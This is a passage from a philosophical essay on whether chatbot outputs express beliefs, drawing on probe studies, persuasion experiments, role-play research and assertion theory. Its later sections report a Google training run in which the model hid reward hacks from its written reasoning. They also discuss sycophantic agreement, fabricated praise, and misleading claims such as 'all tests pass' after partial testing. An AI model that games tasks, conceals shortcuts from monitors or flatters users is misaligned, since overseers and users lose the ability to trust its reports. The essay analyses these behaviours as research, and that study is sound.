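Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. When planning the week, a builder might accept that a delivery will be late even though she thinks it will probably arrive on time. Acceptances influence what people do, can be about any subject and have to be coherent to some extent. A state of acceptance could therefore do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

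What a person accepts changes with the stakes, but her beliefs should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore suggest observing how a model's behaviour changes as researchers vary its instructions, the kind of request, its tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They compare this with research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Biologists had been applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realised that signals from prey affect only a small area of the body, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

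Behaviour alone won't settle whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Someone who is 90% sure that a mushroom is edible may describe it as edible in conversation and still refuse to eat it, because a mistake would do more harm then, even though her belief hasn't changed. To test a model for acceptance, researchers could keep the evidence the same, raise the stakes, and check whether the internal state changes or only the decision does. They would need a probe to measure the internal state and observations of behaviour to identify the decision. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use already combines internal and behavioural evidence, though it doesn't involve changing the stakes.

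### Arguing models out of Madrid

Another way to test for belief is to try to argue a model out of its position. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs have to be stable over time, but suggest that some should last through a conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with five claims that models initially reject: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They were looking for core beliefs, which many other beliefs depend on and which people tend to keep even when they can't answer an argument against them.

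In each conversation, the researchers followed a script of up to 20 challenges, none of which contained evidence about the Earth or Spain. In some, they told the model that it merely repeated its training data and couldn't know anything. In others, they appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over anonymous texts. In the rest, they used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised its way of arguing. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

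Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model give in. The eight models from October 2025 usually gave in within three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Some of the eight newer models, tested in February 2026, resisted appeals to friendship but not philosophical arguments. These models first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, and then that they couldn't justify rejecting any particular claim. The researchers conclude that the five truths didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions.

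The test was strict, because a model failed on a claim if it gave in during any one of five conversations, so the results don't show how often models gave in. The researchers didn't put ordinary beliefs under the same pressure, so the five truths might still be better protected than others. They didn't test people either. After agreeing to a long philosophical argument, a person might also say she can't be certain the Earth is round, but still plan her flights on the assumption that it is.

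It is also doubtful whether the models that endorsed a false claim had changed their minds. One prompt asks the model to state the claim plainly, as "shared ground" with the user and without caveats. A model that follows instructions will do this whatever it believes. GPT-4o agreed to walk with the user on this shared ground, declared the Earth flat, and described how the world looks "from here". Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that a model might be playing along without saying so. If it is, the sentence may have a different content. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is normally a remark about a story, and "The Earth is flat" might similarly be a remark about the picture of the world that the user and the chatbot have agreed to share.

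Sokol and colleagues suggest probing a model at the moment it gives in, to see whether its internal representation of the claim changes too. One could also give the model a task that depends on the claim. If a travel assistant has just declared Barcelona the capital of Spain, and the user asks for a ticket to a meeting at the Spanish parliament, a booking to Madrid would suggest that the assistant was playing along. A booking to Barcelona would be better evidence of a changed belief than anything the assistant had said, though the assistant could still be playing along.

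### What the labels take for granted

People who label sentences for a probe have to interpret them first. Anyone who labels "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true has taken "Tripoli" to refer to the Libyan city and not the one in Lebanon. Levinstein and Herrmann leave out sentences such as "France is hexagonal" because there is no safe way to label them. That makes sense in a test of accuracy, but it removes the sentences whose candidate propositions differ in truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise existing probes for relying on three flawed assumptions and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. An extra class could be useful for sentences like "France is hexagonal", which a two-class probe has to treat as true or false, but it wouldn't show which propositions they might express.

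Herrmann and Levinstein note that most of this research has been about beliefs in sentences, and that it might be better to look at how models represent possibilities. One of their examples shows why this matters. They want a model to give the same verdict on "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", because the two sentences describe the same situation. But a dog has its own right side. If it is facing the camera, a cup on the right of the photograph is on the dog's left, so the first sentence is true from the viewer's position and false from the dog's. A cup has no left side of its own, so the second sentence is naturally understood from the viewer's position, and it is true. A model that gave different verdicts might be incoherent, or it might have taken "right" to mean the dog's right.

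Suppose researchers train a probe on hundreds of short descriptions of photographs, each followed by "The cup is to the right of the dog". The sentence could mean the dog's right or the viewer's right, but the dog faces away from the camera in every photograph, so every label is correct on either reading. Even if the probe were right every time, we wouldn't know which proposition the model's state was about.

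To find out, the researchers could test the probe on photographs in which the dog faces the camera. They could also vary the purpose of the description, so that in some cases a designer wants to crop the photograph and in others a trainer wants to teach the dog to turn to its right. The table shows the verdict on the sentence that each hypothesis predicts.

| Position of the cup in the photograph | Purpose | If "right" is the viewer's | If "right" is the dog's | If the purpose decides |
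|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Cropping | True | False | True |
| Right | Training | True | False | False |
| Left | Cropping | False | True | False |
| Left | Training | False | True | True |

If the verdicts matched one of the last three columns, that would be evidence about which proposition the model associates with the sentence in these conversations. If they changed with trivial differences in wording, there might be no fact about which proposition that is. The researchers should first check that the model has understood the scene by asking it directly where the cup is in the photograph and which side of the dog it is on. They should also train many probes on different samples, because a single probe might classify unfamiliar cases a particular way because of how it was trained, as the 2023 probes did with "not".

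Steering could then test how the model uses this state. Suppose a new description says that the cup is to the right of the dog but doesn't say which way the dog is facing. The researchers push the model's state for that sentence towards "false", then ask which half of the photograph to keep and which way the dog should turn to reach the cup. If the state is about the viewer's right, the answer about the photograph should change more reliably than the answer about turning. If it is about the dog's right, the reverse should happen.

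The same approach would work for "tall", "ready" or "green", whenever researchers can describe a situation in which the candidates differ in truth value. It can't work for the Madrid–Lisbon swap, because all the labels would stay the same, so training would produce the same probe.

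## When an output would express a belief

A person can say something she believes without expressing that belief. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, and the speaker may well believe it, but she isn't telling anyone about Chad. So even if chatbots have beliefs and their outputs have definite content, some further connection between the two is needed for the outputs to express those beliefs.

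### Three conditions

An output expresses the belief that p if:

1. The model believes that p.
2. The output says that p.
3. The belief helps to produce the output in the right way, which means that the output presents p as true because the model takes p to be true.

If the first condition fails, there is no belief for the sentence to match or to come from. Zheng and colleagues describe a visitor to a glass skywalk who says "The skywalk is safe" because she has seen the inspection results and many safe crossings, but who keeps stepping back and expecting the glass to give way. She doesn't believe what she says, though on some accounts of assertion she is entitled to say it because believing it would be reasonable. A similar case for a language model would be a chatbot that gives a different date of birth for an obscure painter each time someone asks.

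The second condition fails in slips of the tongue. The speaker who says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has a belief about cats that helps produce her sentence, but the sentence is about rats. Similarly, a coding assistant that outputs "All tests pass" might have a belief about one project's tests, while the sentence, on a minimalist account, is about all tests in existence.

In the microphone test, only the third condition fails. The speaker may even have picked that sentence because it was the first fact that came to mind. Her belief then helped cause her words, but she still wasn't presenting them as true. Now suppose a user asks a model to translate "N'Djamena est la capitale du Tchad" into English. The model may believe what the translation says, but it would have produced "Lagos is the capital of Chad" if the French sentence had named Lagos instead.

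### What "You are not going to die" says

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. In an example from Kent Bach, a mother says "You are not going to die" to a child who is crying over a small cut. She means that he won't die from the cut, but nothing in the words or the grammar mentions it. Compare:

- what the sentence says, on a minimalist account: there is no time after now at which the child dies;
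- what the mother believes: there is no time after now at which the child dies from this cut.

The proposition the mother's sentence expresses implies the one she believes, but not vice versa. If anyone asked, she would deny what her sentence means. So someone who knew exactly what it means, and assumed she believed it, would attribute to her a belief she rejects.

If a user cuts his finger slicing an onion and asks a chatbot in a panic whether he will die, "You are not going to die" is a sensible answer. If he asks whether everyone dies, the same chatbot will say yes. If we treated the minimal content of the first answer, that he will never die, as the chatbot's belief, we would needlessly attribute contradictory beliefs to it.

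Minimal content can also be too weak. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether anyone has restarted a server since this morning's update, and the output is "Somebody has restarted the server". The minimal content is only that somebody has restarted it at some time.

| Output | Minimal content | Belief one would expect behind it | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are not going to die" | The user will never die | He won't die from this cut | The sentence says more |
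| "Somebody has restarted the server" | Somebody restarted it at some time | Somebody restarted it after this morning's update | The sentence says less |
| "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | Madrid is the capital of Spain | Madrid is the capital of Spain | They match |

This matters for honesty tests that compare a model's outputs with its beliefs. A test that used minimal content would count the reassurance about the cut as a lie, and it would pass the assistant's answer about the server even if the assistant knew that the last restart was in March.

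Minimalists can respond to the human cases. Cappelen and Lepore can say that the mother asserts many things at once, and that the one she believes is that the child won't die from this cut. Bach can say that her belief should match what she means, not the content of her sentence. On either reply, minimal content is often not the belief to attribute, and the match between belief and content depends on what the speaker does with the sentence. But minimal content was attractive for chatbots partly because it didn't require a speaker with anything in mind.

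### What a contextualist can offer

Contextualists can say that, on this occasion, the mother's sentence expresses the proposition that the child won't die from the cut. In Recanati's terms, the conversation has modulated the sentence's meaning. What she says then matches what she believes, and the same is true of the chatbot when it talks to the man with the onion.

How much of a problem this is depends on what modulates the meaning. If the speaker's own beliefs and intentions do, we have to know what a model believes before we can tell what its output means. An interpreter who always chose the reading that fitted the model's beliefs would also never catch it saying something it didn't believe. Suppose a coding assistant runs 40 of a project's 50 tests, all 40 pass, and it outputs "All tests pass". If its internal state is about the tests it ran, and we let that state fix the meaning of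 "all tests", the output is true and honest. But a programmer who had asked about the whole project would have good reason to object.

It seems better to let the user's question and its purpose determine the output's content, as Travis's account suggests. "All tests" then means the 50 tests in the project, whatever state the assistant is in, and the output can fail to match what the assistant believes. But this makes the content less definite and harder to recover outside the conversation. Someone who reads "You are not going to die" in a copied extract can't tell what it means. Even in the original conversation, it could mean a few things, for instance that the user won't die from the cut itself, or that he won't die from any infection it leads to. A chatbot might believe the first and be unsure of the second. There may then be no definite answer to whether its output expresses a belief,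 though we could still say which of the possible meanings it believes.

### Chatbots as characters in a game

Some philosophers think the only beliefs that outputs express are fictional ones. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that outputs are literally meaningless, because chatbots lack communicative intentions and don't follow conventions. Outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe that users play. He relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players should imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger regardless of what its grower intended. In the same way, text can be a prop for imagining that somebody has stated a fact.

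Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a therapist called DOCTOR. Joseph Weizenbaum created the program, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought such programs could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory finds it more plausible that the secretary was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had taken the program for a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

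People can learn real facts from such a game. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where Crotone is. According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false because Siri doesn't say anything. But subtracting the pretence leaves a claim about the film, and how far to trust that claim depends on the system that produced it.

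Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators. Mallory accepts the comparison and treats chatbots as more convincing props, while Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance and not just in appearance. Another problem is that the choice between pretence and delusion assumes that outputs mean nothing. If words in outputs inherit their reference from human use, a user who takes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" at face value is neither pretending nor deluded.

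Fictionalism also implies little about what happens inside the network. Mallory grants that a parrot's brain could represent things even if the parrot's speech has no content, and he says the same of neural networks. So a fictionalist can accept that a model has beliefs and deny only that its outputs have content that matches those beliefs.

### Chatbots as actors

On a related view, outputs have their ordinary content, but a chatbot is like an actor, and its statements belong to the character it plays. Shanahan notes that describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play lets us use words like "believes" fairly freely, because we are then describing a character. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, suggests telling users that they are watching improvised theatre, in which an actor plays someone who is talking to them.

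The comparison fits some outputs very well. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and looked at false claims that the figures would have accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. When prompted to play a figure, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that person every time, but truth probes showed little change in how it represented the claims.

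The researchers also trained models in several ways. They scaled the probe scores so that 0 was a model's average for false statements and 1 was its average for true ones. They then had the model state a false claim and challenged it. Separately, they checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a further question.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Stood by the claim when challenged | Relied on the claim later |
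|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that makes a model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because it concerns different claims, and its probe score covers only those that deny or excuse historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes might track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Still, the results suggest that prompting a model to play a part leaves its beliefs mostly unchanged, whereas training can change them. Character training is harder to interpret because it affected behaviour much more than the probe scores. A dispositionalist could say that the model had largely come to believe Darwin's claims, while a representationalist could say that it was still mostly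 acting.

The default assistant is also a character that developers have trained into a model, so the same question arises about it. But a model's output could still express its belief while it plays a part, just as an actor can believe her lines. An actor who knows some geography and improvises the part of a geography teacher will use what she knows about Spain to decide what the teacher should say. A model that plays a knowledgeable assistant has no script either, so its own representation of Spain's capital probably helps to produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

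Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, found something similar about what characters do. They placed models in stories taken from books and scripts, then compared each character's choices with what the model did without the character's persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. This is evidence about a model's inclinations, not its beliefs, but it suggests that the model affects the character it plays.

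### Whether models can assert

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that models cannot assert anything because they are not cooperative speakers. His argument depends on "discursive respect", a disposition to take a conversational partner's goal properly into account and act accordingly. If a partner wants information, showing this respect normally means trying to get things right for them.

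1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Current models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So current models are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.

Therefore, current models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly. He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, people who receive respect owe it in return, since otherwise they would be taking advantage of the other person. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes it nothing. He infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user, because the user would otherwise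 have to return it. He suggests that the chatbot would need to be vulnerable in some way, for instance to feeling small when others ignore it.

This is the weakest part of Almotahari's argument. He defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh a partner's goals, and a system could have this disposition without being able to suffer. The browser example might show only that nobody can wrong a chatbot, however well disposed it is towards its users. Almotahari answers that a disposition we had no obligation to return would not have the significance of respect. But he also says that respect helps to explain how knowledge passes from speaker to hearer, and a speaker's efforts to get things right seem to help explain this whether or not she can be hurt.

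He also has a more direct reason, that models fabricate so freely that they seem indifferent to truth. This is better evidence, but it applies to some models more than others and weakens as models become more accurate.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while one trained further for correctness may meet the first but fails the second. According to Williams and Bayne, they think it fails the second because losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, which has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, and think it would be implausible to say that we had sanctioned it. Schlangen similarly holds that to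 assert something is to take on a commitment, and that breaking a commitment must have consequences for the person who made it. He thinks a chatbot's statement can change what a hearer believes, but doesn't entitle her to rely on it as a person's word would.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is on the way to asserting, although she may barely understand the norms of assertion and adults hold her to them only loosely, for instance by correcting her when she calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur. Chatbots also have some features of asserters, such as defending, explaining and withdrawing their statements. Williams and Bayne think it plausible that chatbots have implicitly picked up these norms.

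Zheng and colleagues' tests of 12 models give this last point mixed support. The models mostly recognised that "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is odd as an assertion, and accepted it much more often if Robin was reading the first half aloud. The researchers then asked the models what they could say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker must be in if she says a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. For a situation like that of the skywalk visitor, the models answered that they would say only that the skywalk isn't safe. But when they interpreted someone else's "It is safe, but I don't believe it is", they answered that she might be in that situation. Some models named Moore in most of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement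 on speakers.

The dispute over assertion has limited bearing on whether outputs express beliefs. People can express beliefs in a private diary, where nobody can sanction them or cooperate with them, and liars make assertions that don't express their beliefs. Almotahari says his argument is compatible with models knowing a good deal about the world. The third condition does require an output to present something as true, and Butlin and Viebahn's descriptive function may be enough for that.

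### When training loosens the link

Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, but it is risky to treat this text as a record of what they believe. Google described an example in October 2026, a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts, also called reward hacks, are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly, such as writing code that passes the grader's tests but doesn't solve the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

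*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts appeared 26% more often in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

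The result shows that a model's failure to mention something is poor evidence about what it believes. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The result also shows that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which is another reason not to treat such text as an automatic readout.

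The figures don't show that the model knew it was taking the unmentioned shortcuts. It may have represented them as shortcuts without saying so, or training may have produced shortcuts that it no longer represented as such. Researchers could look for an internal state that accompanies the shortcuts the model mentions and check whether it also accompanies the unmentioned ones. If it does, the penalty stopped the text from expressing the belief but didn't remove the belief.

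The figures also don't show that what a model writes is unrelated to what it believes. Leaving something out isn't the same as saying something false, and the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end of the run. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. It also penalized certain words, which is an unusual pressure, and nothing comparable discourages a model from mentioning Madrid.

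### Fabrication, flattery and lies

When ChatGPT praised a line about Instagram that Guinzburg had never written, it most likely had no belief about what her essay contained. If so, the first condition fails, and the output does not express a belief about the essay.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model asserts "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper argues that models trained on human feedback systematically make assertions without access to grounds for them. But people often believe things without good grounds, so the lack of grounds doesn't show that the model has no belief about the meeting. We could ask it the time of the meeting in several fresh conversations. If its answers vary, it probably has no belief. If it always says three and plans the rest of the day around that, it may have a groundless belief, and the output may express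 it. In either case, "liar" is too harsh, because lying requires believing that what one says is false.

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is more complicated because it can break the link in different places. Suppose a user says he thinks his business plan is sound, and the chatbot agrees. There are at least three possibilities:

- The chatbot believes the plan is unsound and says otherwise to please him, so the output doesn't match its belief.
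- It believes the plan is sound, but would have agreed with him whatever he said, so the belief isn't what produced the output.
- His remark has convinced it, so the output does express a belief, although one that it formed too easily.

To separate these three possibilities, researchers could give the chatbot a decision that depends on the plan and that the user won't see, such as how much of a third party's money to invest. This would be more useful than asking again after the user has changed his mind, which won't separate them because the chatbot may switch sides in all three cases. A refusal to invest would suggest the first possibility. If the chatbot invests, researchers could repeat the test in a conversation where the user never gave his opinion. If it still invests, it had its own reasons to think the plan sound, as in the second possibility. If it now refuses, the user probably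 convinced it, as in the third.

To lie, a speaker must present what he says as true. So a model that denies that DNA exists because a user asked it to play Darwin isn't lying to that user, even if it represents the denial as false. It might be lying if it said the same thing to someone who wanted help with her biology homework.

Whether some outputs are lies also depends on their content. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example knows that nobody has restarted the server since March, but outputs "Somebody has restarted the server" because the user hopes the answer is yes. On a minimalist account, the sentence is true and the assistant believes it, so the assistant has misled the user without lying, unless it also asserted that the restart came after the update. On a contextualist account on which the user's question determines the content, the assistant has lied.
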